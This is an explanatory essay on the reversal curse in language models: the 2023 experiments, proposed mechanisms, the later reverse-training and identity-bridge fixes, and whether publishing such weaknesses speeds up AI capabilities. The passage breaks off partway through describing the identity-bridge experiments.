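# Does publishing the weaknesses of language models speed up AI progress? The reversal curse and other cases

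## What is the reversal curse, and why was its publication questioned?

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. Suppose a model's training text contains the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". The model may then correctly answer who Tereshkova was, yet fail to name her when asked for the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described and named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They came to it from AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control and stop them doing harm.

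Some readers wondered whether safety researchers should have published the reversal curse at all. A company that builds language models can read about a weakness, fix it, and end up with a better model. That is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe. How serious the drawback is depends on what the weakness is, how much it matters in practice, and how much the paper helped someone who wanted to fix it.

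### How a language model learns a fact

An autoregressive language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The models in the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-1, are all autoregressive. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a huge quantity of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Next-token prediction is the model's training objective, meaning the task it is scored on.

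This differs from reading and remembering. One commenter on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, the forum post that announced the paper, suggested dropping the phrase "the LLM read its corpus" because the model actually computed predictions, which changed its weights.

One sentence from the experiments is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the model predicts the film's title, it has already seen the name, so training raises the probability of the title given the name. The model predicts "Daphne Barrington" at the start of the document, before it has seen the title, so this sentence never requires it to produce the name from the title.

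Unlike training, putting a fact in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use the whole prompt when it computes its answer, so if both names are there, it can copy the one it needs. Drawing conclusions from facts in the prompt is called in-context reasoning. When the facts come only from training, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning, and the reversal curse occurs only in that case.

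### Fictitious celebrities

To test for the failure, Berglund and colleagues needed facts that appeared in a model's training data in only one order. Real facts are poorly suited to this because outsiders do not know exactly what is in a commercial model's training data, and well-known facts tend to appear there in both orders. So the researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities, including Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then finetuned GPT-3 on the invented facts, which means they further trained the already trained model on a smaller set of data.

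The researchers used three groups of thirty facts. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, because the researchers hoped the model would learn the general pattern that facts can be stated in either order. Every fact appeared in thirty paraphrases. They then tested each fact from the first two groups with ten new phrasings.

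When the question followed the same order as the training data, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. The second figure is lower partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name. When the order was reversed, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0% respectively.

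A model that never gives the right name may still have partly learned it, because training might have made that name a thousand times more likely but still less likely than some other answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with the probability of a random name from the same dataset. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, with three finetuning runs at each size, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. That probably means little, because all the runs used the same facts, but the results give no sign that the models had partly learned the reverse.

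### Real celebrities and reversed instructions

To test whether the failure also affected facts that people really ask about, rather than just invented ones, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. GPT-4 got the parent right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of those parents, and it succeeded for 33%. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

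People usually quote the two percentages side by side, which understates the gap. The 33% covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the comparison on those pairs is 100% against 33%. The 33% is also generous, since the researchers asked ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. They asked repeatedly because the question was for any child, and the model might have named a sibling. The average over single tries was 28%.

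This is still the weakest of the experiments as evidence for the curse, and the researchers called their conclusions from it tentative. They could not check the order in which each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to the curse. To get around that, the researchers ran the test on Llama-1 models that had no such training, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. The Tom Cruise example has also held up poorly. *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* notes that GPT-4 could sometimes get it right with a different prompt, and the researchers conceded in the comments that they had chosen a bad example, because different sources call his mother by different names. They expected more reliable failures for less famous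 actors who do not share a surname with their parent. All these scores come from 2023 models and don't show how later models perform.

The remaining experiment tested instructions rather than facts. The researchers finetuned Llama-1 models of three sizes on 1,100 question-and-answer pairs. Some models saw instructions with the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and others saw instructions with the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. The researchers then tested the models on the other 100 questions, for which they had seen only the instructions. Models trained on question-first instructions scored above 80%, and models trained on answer-first instructions scored below 7%. The researchers attributed even those few correct answers to chance,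 since a model could occasionally answer correctly by repeating a related answer from its training.

### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues wrote that they tried several ways to help the models generalize and that "nothing helps". The list is fairly long:

- larger models, and models from a different family (Llama-1 as well as GPT-3)
- a sweep over training settings such as the learning rate
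- many paraphrases of each fact, which had helped models generalize in the team's earlier work
- other facts in both orders alongside the one-order facts
- question-and-answer pairs in place of plain statements
- a larger dataset of 40,000 documents
- prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and trains only an added input

The most important result is that larger models did no better than smaller ones. Many weaknesses of language models shrink as the models grow, so a developer can wait for those to go away, but nothing in the 2023 data suggested that the reversal curse would.

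"Nothing helps" is a narrower claim than it seems, however. A commenter asked why the team had not tried the obvious approach of training on reversed text. Berglund and colleagues answered that they had been looking for counterexamples, setups in which a model infers the reverse without ever seeing a document in that order, rather than a practical workaround. They agreed that training on reversed text would probably work.

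GPT-3 could reverse a fact when the fact was in the prompt. The researchers repeated the celebrity test on GPT-3 without finetuning, giving it three solved examples, then stating each fact in one order and asking for it in the other. Accuracy was 100% in both directions at every model size, except for one score of 96.67% for the smallest model. So GPT-3 could do the reasoning, but it couldn't get from the description back to the name when the fact was only in its weights.

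Some readers doubted that the reversal curse was a failure at all. One commenter on the forum pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", and that a model that flipped every sentence containing "is" would produce nonsense. This is true of "A is B" as a general formula, but *The Reversal Curse* deals mostly with descriptions that fit one individual, where the reverse does follow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. Training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation, and the test is whether the model can get from B to A under the inverse relation, R⁻¹. The verb "is" has no special role in this definition. For example, if R is "has as mother", then R⁻¹ is "is the mother of".

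"The Reversal Curse" also gives an answer that does not depend on logic. People often state the same fact in both orders, so text that contains "A is B" is more likely than other text to contain "B is A". A good statistical learner would therefore raise the probability of the reversed sentence at least a little, but GPT-3 did not raise it at all.

### Why it happens

Berglund and colleagues only sketched a possible cause. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may change its internal representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help the model answer later questions about B, but the update is what they call "myopic". It depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model will later need to predict A from B.

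In the comments on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, compared a stored fact to an entry in a one-way look-up table. In his example, an early part of the network detects that the token "Cruise" follows the token "Tom", and a later unit responds to that combination by pushing the output towards "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". The reverse would require a different unit that detects "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the input and pushes the output towards "Tom". Training on the forward sentence does nothing to produce such a unit. Nanda therefore found the result unsurprising, although another commenter said that he would confidently have predicted the opposite for the largest models.

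Later work has mostly supported the sketch. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves it for a simplified model that stores its associations in a single matrix. Training on forward facts alone fills in the block of the matrix that links A to B and leaves the block that links B to A at zero. For every reversed question, the right answer then gets exactly the same score as any other candidate, so the model can only guess. The 2023 comparison with random names also found GPT-3 guessing.

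In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) experimented on models that *can* reverse facts. They found that the models succeeded only if training had required them to predict the first-named entity, the A in "A is B". Even then, the evidence suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact they could read from either end. This fits Nanda's table fairly well, but the cause is not settled. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* traces the failure to the way transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, represent concepts. It gives the possibility that an explanation could help improve models as one reason for studying the failure.

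### What the paper left open

*The Reversal Curse* contained no fix, but it listed questions for other researchers, some of which could have been starting points for improving models. It asked why the failure happens, whether models that are not autoregressive share it, and whether it extends to other relations, such as logical implication or the position of objects in space. It also proposed searching real training data for facts that occur in only one order. Anyone could continue the work cheaply, because the code was public and the team had spent about $100 on OpenAI's models for each of the first two experiments.

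It was also unclear whether people have the same trouble. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have documented similar effects for other sequences, but the authors knew of no human case as stark as GPT-3's.

The curse's practical effect was the most important item on the list for the dispute about publication. The training data of large models is so varied that most useful facts probably appear in both orders, which may hide the curse in ordinary use. Facts that few people write about are less likely to appear in both orders. If the curse affects only those facts, a developer who removed it would gain something, but perhaps not much.

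### The question to Owain Evans

Two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, came across the reversal curse during an earlier project on out-of-context reasoning. Safety researchers care about that ability because a model that can piece together facts from its training data might work out things about itself and its situation that nobody told it. Berglund and colleagues, who had not set out to improve language models, explained in the forum discussion that they wanted to know which inferences of this kind models can and cannot make.

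One commenter in the same discussion didn't find this reason sufficient, and thought such research could do a great deal for capabilities and much less for safety. Capabilities are what a model can do across tasks, as distinct from how safe or controllable it is. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that occurs as a side effect of research done for another purpose, such as safety. Before the reversal curse was published, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and urged researchers to consider the balance between safety and capabilities.

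Max Kaufmann, a co-author of the paper, raised the question again in August 2024, when Owain Evans, who had managed the project, was a guest on the podcast The Inside View. Kaufmann sent in a question over Twitter asking whether results like the reversal curse could lead to improvements in capabilities. The host, Michaël Trazzi, read it out and also asked whether research into how models work might shorten the time until very powerful AI arrives.

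In the transcript *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said that he had considered the risk of speeding up AI progress and that the team had consulted someone at a leading AI company before release. He said that any work that helps people understand language models could also help them make the models more useful. He guessed that the effect so far had been relatively small on the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. A fix that improves a small research model changes little at that level unless it also improves frontier models. Evans was speaking about this kind of research in general, and he offered no measurement for the reversal curse.

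## How could publishing a weakness speed up AI development?

Evans gave no figure to support his guess that the effect is relatively small. Nobody can observe the effect directly, but we can list what would have to happen for a paper like *The Reversal Curse* to bring more powerful AI sooner, and then look for evidence on each step.

### From a paper to a more capable model

Publishing a weakness speeds up AI development only if all of these are true:

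1. Developers did not know about the weakness and would not soon have found it themselves.
2. The paper leads somebody to a fix.
3. The fix works in very large models, and the improvement is worth what it costs.
4. A leading developer adopts it.
5. The improvement is general enough to bring later capabilities forward.

How much a fix speeds up AI development depends partly on how general it is. Suppose a company fixed the reversal curse and its model could now name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Users would get better answers to some trivia questions, but that alone would not lead any sooner to a model that can plan experiments or write large programs. One commenter on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues thought the curse was probably one example of a broader class of poor generalization. If so, a fix for the whole class would be far more useful than one that only reversed facts.

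A company may also decide that a fix costs too much. Training on every document both forwards and backwards would roughly double the text it had to process, and it might improve its model more by spending the same money on new text.

One of the paper's authors replied to the commenter who feared a large effect on capabilities and gave three reasons to expect a small one. First, nobody had noticed the curse before, so it could not be limiting models much. Second, many facts appear in both orders, as the paper had pointed out. Third, bidirectional models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words from the text on both sides, probably do not have the problem, so developers could already have switched to them if solving it were valuable.

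All three reasons concern the value of a fix, and the last is the weakest. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports that BERT-like models have worse trouble with facts, even in the forward direction. When such a model fills in half of "Meta Platforms", it learns to link "Meta" with "Platforms" instead of linking the company with the person who works there. A developer who switched to BERT would therefore lose more than they gained by avoiding the reversal curse. The fact that nobody switched shows that this fix had too many drawbacks, but it is little evidence of how valuable a fix with fewer drawbacks would be.

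### Symptom, cause, test and remedy

Papers about weaknesses differ in how much they help someone build a better model. A paper can describe a symptom, identify a cause, provide a test or offer a remedy, and many papers do more than one of these.

A symptom is the bare observation that models fail at something. *The Reversal Curse* mostly described a symptom. Publishing a symptom saves developers the trouble of finding the failure, but they still have to work out what to do about it.

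Knowing the cause of a weakness shortens the search for a fix, because it suggests which changes could work. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, suggested a possible cause of models learning a fact in one order but not the other. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. They suggested that the lower layers represent words the model has already seen, while the upper layers work out the details of the words it is about to predict. "George Washington" at the start of a sentence and "George Washington" as an answer would then depend on different parts of the network, and an update to one part would not directly change the other. They added that this holds as long as the layers do not share weights. An engineer could therefore try making the layers share weights,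 although this might not work.

A test, meaning a set of questions with a score, speeds up the search for a fix and helps show that the fix works, because a developer can change something in training and see whether the score changes. Berglund and colleagues released their code and the list of celebrities GPT-4 could not identify from their parents' names. The discussion under their post explained how to try the test on ChatGPT or Claude by asking who a celebrity's parent is, then asking for the parent's child in a separate conversation. Allen-Zhu and Li went further and presented their experimental setting as a testbed for researchers who want to improve how models handle knowledge.

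A paper helps developers most when it includes a remedy, because they then only have to test whether the fix works in a large model at a reasonable price. In a later version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting some training documents so that facts also appear in reverse, and adding line numbers to important texts. They wrote that such strategies could inform the development of industrial-scale models. So two papers about the same failure, published within days of each other, differed a good deal in how much they could help a developer.

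A company still may not adopt a fix, and the gain may not be general. Both are less uncertain when someone has already tested the fix in a large model, which reduces the risk of paying for an expensive training run and getting nothing.

### Drawing attention to a known problem

A paper can also have an effect when developers already know about the weakness. A company's engineers may have a long list of known problems and no plans to work on most of them. If a paper gives one of those problems a memorable name and an example that anyone can try, the engineers may move it up the list, or researchers elsewhere may publish a fix. The first condition is therefore slightly too strict, and should be that developers would not soon have worked on the weakness, whether or not they knew about it.

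*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had already reported the asymmetry between orders in 2022. The paper introduced a method for changing one stored fact by directly altering a model's weights, but the edits worked in only one direction. The model stored "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement with the landmark first, so changing both took two edits. This was a clear sign of the problem, but the paper presented it as a limitation of the editing method, and a reader could easily have thought it was specific to that method.

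The 2023 paper got a very different reception. The forum post drew 74 comments, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to the work. Gwern, a writer on AI who took part in the discussion, complained that the research was too half-baked for so much attention, because nobody had yet checked the obvious fixes. Researchers were still working on the failure two years later, when *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* offered a new explanation.

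Publishing a weakness can also slow progress by drawing researchers away from more useful work. Some of those who spent 2024 on the reversal curse might have found a larger improvement elsewhere. The net effect depends on what they would have worked on instead, which nobody recorded.

### A worked estimate

Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrives because of a publication. If a model with some ability appears in March, but would have appeared in May had the paper not been published, the acceleration is two months. A paper can lead to a popular fix and still cause no counterfactual acceleration if someone else would have found the same fix by the same date.

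Before publication, the authors can only estimate an expected value. Grouping the five conditions into three chances keeps the sum short:

expected gain = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × T

P₁ is the chance that the paper leads to a fix that developers would not otherwise have had so soon. P₂ is the chance that the fix works at scale and is worth its cost. P₃ is the chance that a leading developer adopts it and that the gain is general. T is the number of months saved if all of that happens. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates of the effect of the reversal curse or any other real weakness.

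| Input | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁: a fix that developers would not have had so soon | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| P₂: works at scale and is worth its cost | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| P₃: adopted, with a general gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| T: months saved | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 0.009 months (about six and a half hours) | 0.4 months (about twelve days) | 44 |

None of the inputs in either column is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of 44. P₃ contributes the most to this difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 in the low case, with the other inputs unchanged, increases the result from 6.5 hours to about 33 hours.

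Each probability is conditional on the earlier parts having come true. P₃, for example, is the chance that companies adopt a fix that works in large models and is worth its cost. Companies adopt few of the ideas they read about, but they adopt fixes like this much more often, so an estimate based on ideas in general would be too low. Someone who makes the same mistake with each probability will multiply several numbers that are all too small, and will conclude that publishing almost any weakness is harmless.

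The expected gain is also an average over very different outcomes. In the low case, the paper has a 0.9% chance of saving a month and otherwise saves no time. In the high case, it has a one in five chance of saving two months. The low figure is for a single paper, and a hundred like it would save 0.9 months on average if their gains added up. They might not, because developers can only work on so many things at once.

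Ordinary experiments can help with P₂. Researchers can test a fix in models of increasing size to see whether the benefit persists, though only a few companies can afford to test the largest ones. A company knows whether it has adopted a fix but may not disclose it. Generality is harder to assess, because a developer usually changes many things between models and can't easily tell how much each change contributed.

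P₁ and T are even harder to estimate, because both depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened if the weakness had not been published, which nobody can observe. P₂ is the easiest input to test by experiment, but it contributes least to the difference between the two columns. An author who wants a small or large answer can therefore get it by adjusting inputs that no reader can check.

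### Who else had found the reversal curse?

History offers some evidence about P₁, because researchers elsewhere sometimes turn out to have found the same weakness. The reversal curse is a well-documented example.

Grosse and colleagues published their work in August 2023, the month before *The Reversal Curse*. They wanted to know which training texts contribute most to a given output. The direct method would be to add a text to the training data, train the model again and compare the results, but no one can afford to do that for thousands of texts. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining:

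influence of text z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f is the quantity of interest, in this case the log-probability of a particular answer. L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the text z, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The expression −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) estimates how the weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training. Combining it with ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer's log-probability. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of weights. Grosse and colleagues' main technical contribution was an approximation that let them apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

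The researchers noticed the effect of word order in results for the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington". The most influential texts all mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote texts about fictional subjects, such as Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much each text would influence the model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a text made little difference as long as the name came after the office, but putting the name first cut the influence sharply. The influence that remained stayed the same when they deleted the office from the text. The text was making the name "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, and the model had learned nothing usable about who was president.

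The same thing happened with translation. For a prompt that asked for an English-to-Mandarin translation, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence at least tenfold. The one pair of texts they print in full shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a text with no English scored 0.020, so little of the influence above that baseline remained.

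This evidence is indirect. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the end of training, and Grosse and colleagues said that models might still learn to generalize across word orders in ways that the method misses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. On its own, the Anthropic result would be a strong hint of a reversal failure. It is more convincing because Berglund and colleagues found the same failure in finetuning experiments, which don't rely on influence functions.

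Allen-Zhu and Li used a more direct method. They trained models from scratch, so they knew every sentence the models had seen and the order of the facts in it. In the main experiments, the training text consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. The models were trained on everyone's biography, but on questions and answers about only half of the people. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked them about the other half. A model that had learned to answer a certain kind of question should have been able to answer it about these people too.

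Models answered ordinary questions, such as where a named person was born, with an average accuracy above 96% if the training text contained several versions of each biography, with different wording and shuffled sentences. On reversed questions, accuracy was close to zero, even when the question supplied all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name. Mixing the questions in with the biographies from the start of training did not help, and neither did larger models or fifty times as much data. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies so that the name came after some of the facts, which meant the questions were no longer reversed.

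Their models learned the facts during full training and failed in the same way as the finetuned ones. This answers the objection that finetuning on a few thousand examples might teach facts more shallowly than full training does. The two researchers also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the following sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

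According to a note on the paper, it circulated inside Meta, where Allen-Zhu works, on 18 September 2023 and became public on 25 September, a few days after *The Reversal Curse*. So some people at Meta probably knew about the failure before Berglund and colleagues announced it, and Anthropic's researchers certainly did. Evans counted three projects that had each found the curse in some form: his own team's, Anthropic's, and one from AI researcher David Krueger's group. Allen-Zhu and Li's project is a fourth. Evans called the curse a basic result for anyone who starts exploring the area.

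This weakens the argument that publication gave leading developers new information. It is also hard to reconcile with the first reason in the author's reply on the forum, that nobody had noticed the curse before. If nobody had noticed it, the curse was perhaps unimportant, but the paper gave developers new information. The evidence favors the view that several groups had noticed it, which means that the failure was conspicuous enough to interest researchers at two large AI companies and that the paper gave them less new information. Even so, a few researchers at a company can know about a failure without the people who train its main models knowing or caring.

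### How often do scientists find the same thing?

Historians and sociologists have long collected examples of simultaneous discovery, in which people working separately reach the same result at about the same time, so the reversal curse may not be unusual. In the 1930s, Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented the jet engine independently. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the rule, and that when a discovery had only one discoverer, it was usually because the first person to publish had forestalled the others.

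If Merton was right, publishing a weakness rarely reveals anything that others would not have found anyway. But as Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list of examples cannot show how common something is, so he turns to surveys. In 1966, the sociologist Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published a result of theirs before they could. Of those who replied, 63% said this had happened to them at least once, and 16% more than once.

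Those figures cover a whole career. For a single discovery, Clancy's tentative estimate, as (Roughly) Daily reports it, is only 2 to 3%. The figures are compatible because a scientist who publishes forty papers, each with a 2.5% chance that someone else makes the discovery first, has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Clancy puts the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8%.

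These low rates probably understate how often someone else would have made the same discovery. Once a result is published, other people who were close to it tend to stop or cite it, so their unfinished work isn't counted. Merton made this point about forestalled discoveries. An article on INSEAD Knowledge describes a newer method that automatically builds lists of recent simultaneous discoveries from open sources. These lists are more systematic than the historians' collections, but they cannot include a discovery that someone abandoned after seeing a rival's paper.

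The averages also mix different kinds of work. A weakness that anyone can find by typing questions into a public chatbot is more likely to have several discoverers than one that takes a year of specialized mathematics. Researchers deciding whether to publish a particular paper learn more by asking who else is working on the topic than from an average for all of science.

Even if another group is certain to rediscover a weakness, T could be a week or ten years, and any speed-up from publishing comes entirely from that gap. For the reversal curse, considered only as a symptom, the gap was close to zero. Grosse and colleagues' result had already been public for weeks when Berglund and colleagues published, and Allen-Zhu and Li's paper would still have appeared on 25 September if Berglund and colleagues had held theirs back.

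It is harder to say when, if ever, the subject would have attracted as much attention without the paper. Grosse and colleagues reported the effect of word order in one subsection of a very long paper on another topic. Allen-Zhu and Li described the failure as one of several problems with how models handle knowledge, under the plainer name "inverse search". Either paper might have prompted as much work on reversals a little later, or the subject might have stayed as obscure as it was in 2022.

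## How have later papers tried to fix the reversal curse?

Fixes for the reversal curse began to appear within two months of the 2023 paper, and researchers were still publishing new ones in 2026. Ordinary training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" never requires a model to predict the name from the title, and all of the fixes address this gap. A developer can either change the text so that the name also comes after the title, or keep the text and change the training objective so that the model has to fill in the name while it can see the title.

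### Training on text backwards

When Berglund and colleagues announced the reversal curse, a commenter suggested training on reversed text. Six months later, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), using a method they designed specifically to fix the curse. Allen-Zhu had already found the failure in his work with Li, so he might well have looked for a fix even if Berglund and colleagues had not published.

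In reverse training, the model reads every text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed. It still predicts the next token each time. The difficulty is in choosing what to reverse, as the Barrington sentence shows:

| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| Original | Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time. |
| Word reversal | . Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
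| Entity-preserving reversal | . A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random segment reversal | Through Time. / of A Journey / the director / Daphne Barrington is |

In all three reversed versions the name comes after the title, so the model has to predict the name from the title. But word reversal also teaches it to write the name backwards, as "Barrington Daphne". Entity-preserving reversal avoids this by using a separate program to find names and keep the words of each name in order. Random segment reversal doesn't need that program. It cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to a maximum, and reverses their order, with a special marker between them (the slashes in the table). The cuts fall in different places each time the text comes up, so the name often stays intact.

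Golovneva and colleagues first tried these versions on made-up code words. The model was trained on pairs in one order and half of them in the opposite order too, then had to work out the remaining reversals. Ordinary training scored 0%. Word reversal scored 95.8% when each name had two words but only 2.0% when it had five. Entity-preserving reversal scored 100% at every length, as did random-segment reversal when the segments could be at least as long as the names.

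"Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse" also tested its method on the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where it worked only narrowly. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99.0% of the time. Asked for only the last name, it scored 0.3%, apparently because it has to write the first name before the last. A model trained with word reversal scored 99.3% on last names and zero on full names. No version could name a person from their birth date alone. Reverse training seems to teach the model to produce particular words in a particular order rather than to recall a fact in either direction.

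The best-known results come from finetuning Llama-2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on invented celebrities like those in the 2023 experiments. With random segments, accuracy at naming a person from a description rose from 0% to 99%. After training with the description first, accuracy at producing a description from a name rose from 4% to 70%. Entity-preserving reversal reached 89.7% on the first task but only 6.0% on the second, because it keeps names in order but scrambles descriptions. The scoring was fairly generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right text appeared anywhere in the model's first 64 tokens. The improvement is still large for a test on which earlier work had found that nothing helped.

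A model trained this way might reverse things it shouldn't. For example, "Alice likes Bob" does not mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, tested this with chains of three items, where the model had to say what came before the middle item and what came after it. When the reversed text had no marker, the model gave the item from the wrong side 44% of the time. With a marker, it got every question right. So the model needs some signal that the text is reversed, and it can then treat that text rather like a second language.

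### Does reverse training make models better in general?

In the paper's most relevant experiment for AI progress in general, Golovneva and colleagues trained models from scratch on real text and tested them on standard benchmarks.

These models had 1.4 billion weights. The reverse-trained ones processed 1 trillion tokens in both directions, for a total of 2 trillion. The team compared them with two ordinary models. One was trained once on the same trillion tokens, which took half as much computing. The other was trained once on 2 trillion tokens, which took the same amount of computing but used twice as much data. The last column of the table shows the share of celebrities the model could name in a single try when given a parent's name.

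| Training of the 1.4-billion-weight model | Text available | Tokens processed | Average on nine benchmarks | Parent to celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same data | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 47.5 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, same computing | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 49.4 | 0.9% |
| Reverse, random segments | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 48.8 | 1.6% |
| Reverse, words with 5% entity-preserving | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 47.6 | 3.6% |

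The benefit of reverse training depends on whether a developer is short of text or computing power. A developer with plenty of fresh text and a fixed computing budget would lose 0.6 points by using half the budget on reversed text. One who has run out of good text but can still pay for computing would gain 1.3 points. The second developer would get more out of the same data, which would be useful even if nobody cared about reversed facts. A general gain like this could make later capabilities arrive sooner.

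The evidence for it is thin, though. The comparison leaves out an ordinary model trained twice on the same trillion tokens, which is probably what a developer who had run out of text would try first. Without it, some or all of the 1.3 points might come from the extra computation rather than from the reversal. The version that was best at naming celebrities also gained almost nothing on the benchmarks, while the version with the higher benchmark average was less than half as good at naming them. If fixing the reversal curse were what improved the models, the version better at naming celebrities should also have scored higher on the benchmarks.

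In the last column, reverse training raised the model's score on real celebrities from under 1% to only 3.6%, or to 10.4% if one correct answer in ten tries counts as a success. A larger model would probably score higher, because small models know few celebrities in either direction. But these scores are far below the 99% in the finetuning test, where the model had only a small set of facts to learn.

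### Sentences that say nothing

A team at UC Berkeley wanted to fix the curse without reversing any text. Their method, described in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. For the running example, these would be "The name of Daphne Barrington is Daphne Barrington" and an equivalent sentence for her film. It is surprising that these sentences could help, because they contain no information about who directed what.

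The explanation depends on which of several ways of storing the same facts training tends to produce. The proof concerns a very simple model that stores its associations in a matrix, where each number sets how strongly one input raises the score of one output. Many matrices would give the right answers on the training data, but in this model gradient descent (the standard training procedure) tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few simple patterns can account for the whole matrix.

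A toy version with a single fact shows the effect. Suppose that the training data forces three of the four numbers to be 1, and x is the reverse association that nobody trained:

| | Input: Daphne Barrington | Input: A Journey Through Time |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Daphne Barrington | 1 (identity sentence) | x (reverse) |
| Output: A Journey Through Time | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (identity sentence) |

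Without the identity sentences, the two numbers they account for would be 0. The nuclear norm would then be 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model would never store the reverse fact. With the identity sentences it is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

If x = 0, this is √5, or about 2.24. If x = 1, it is 2, the smallest value it can take. A matrix with the same number everywhere is simpler than one with a missing entry, so training fills in that entry, which represents the reverse fact. The toy version ignores relations such as "directed" and all the other facts in the data. The full proof includes them and shows that the right answer to a reversed question scores higher than every wrong one.

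The proof also makes some convenient assumptions, in particular that the model represents a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites from the start. The team defends this as an idealized version of what a model learns in its earlier training. Real models are messier. When the team finetuned Llama-3.2, a Meta model with 1 billion weights, sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not teach the model to reverse the facts.

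What did work was a rewritten version. For each of 100 invented couples, the model trained on question-and-answer forms of these sentences:

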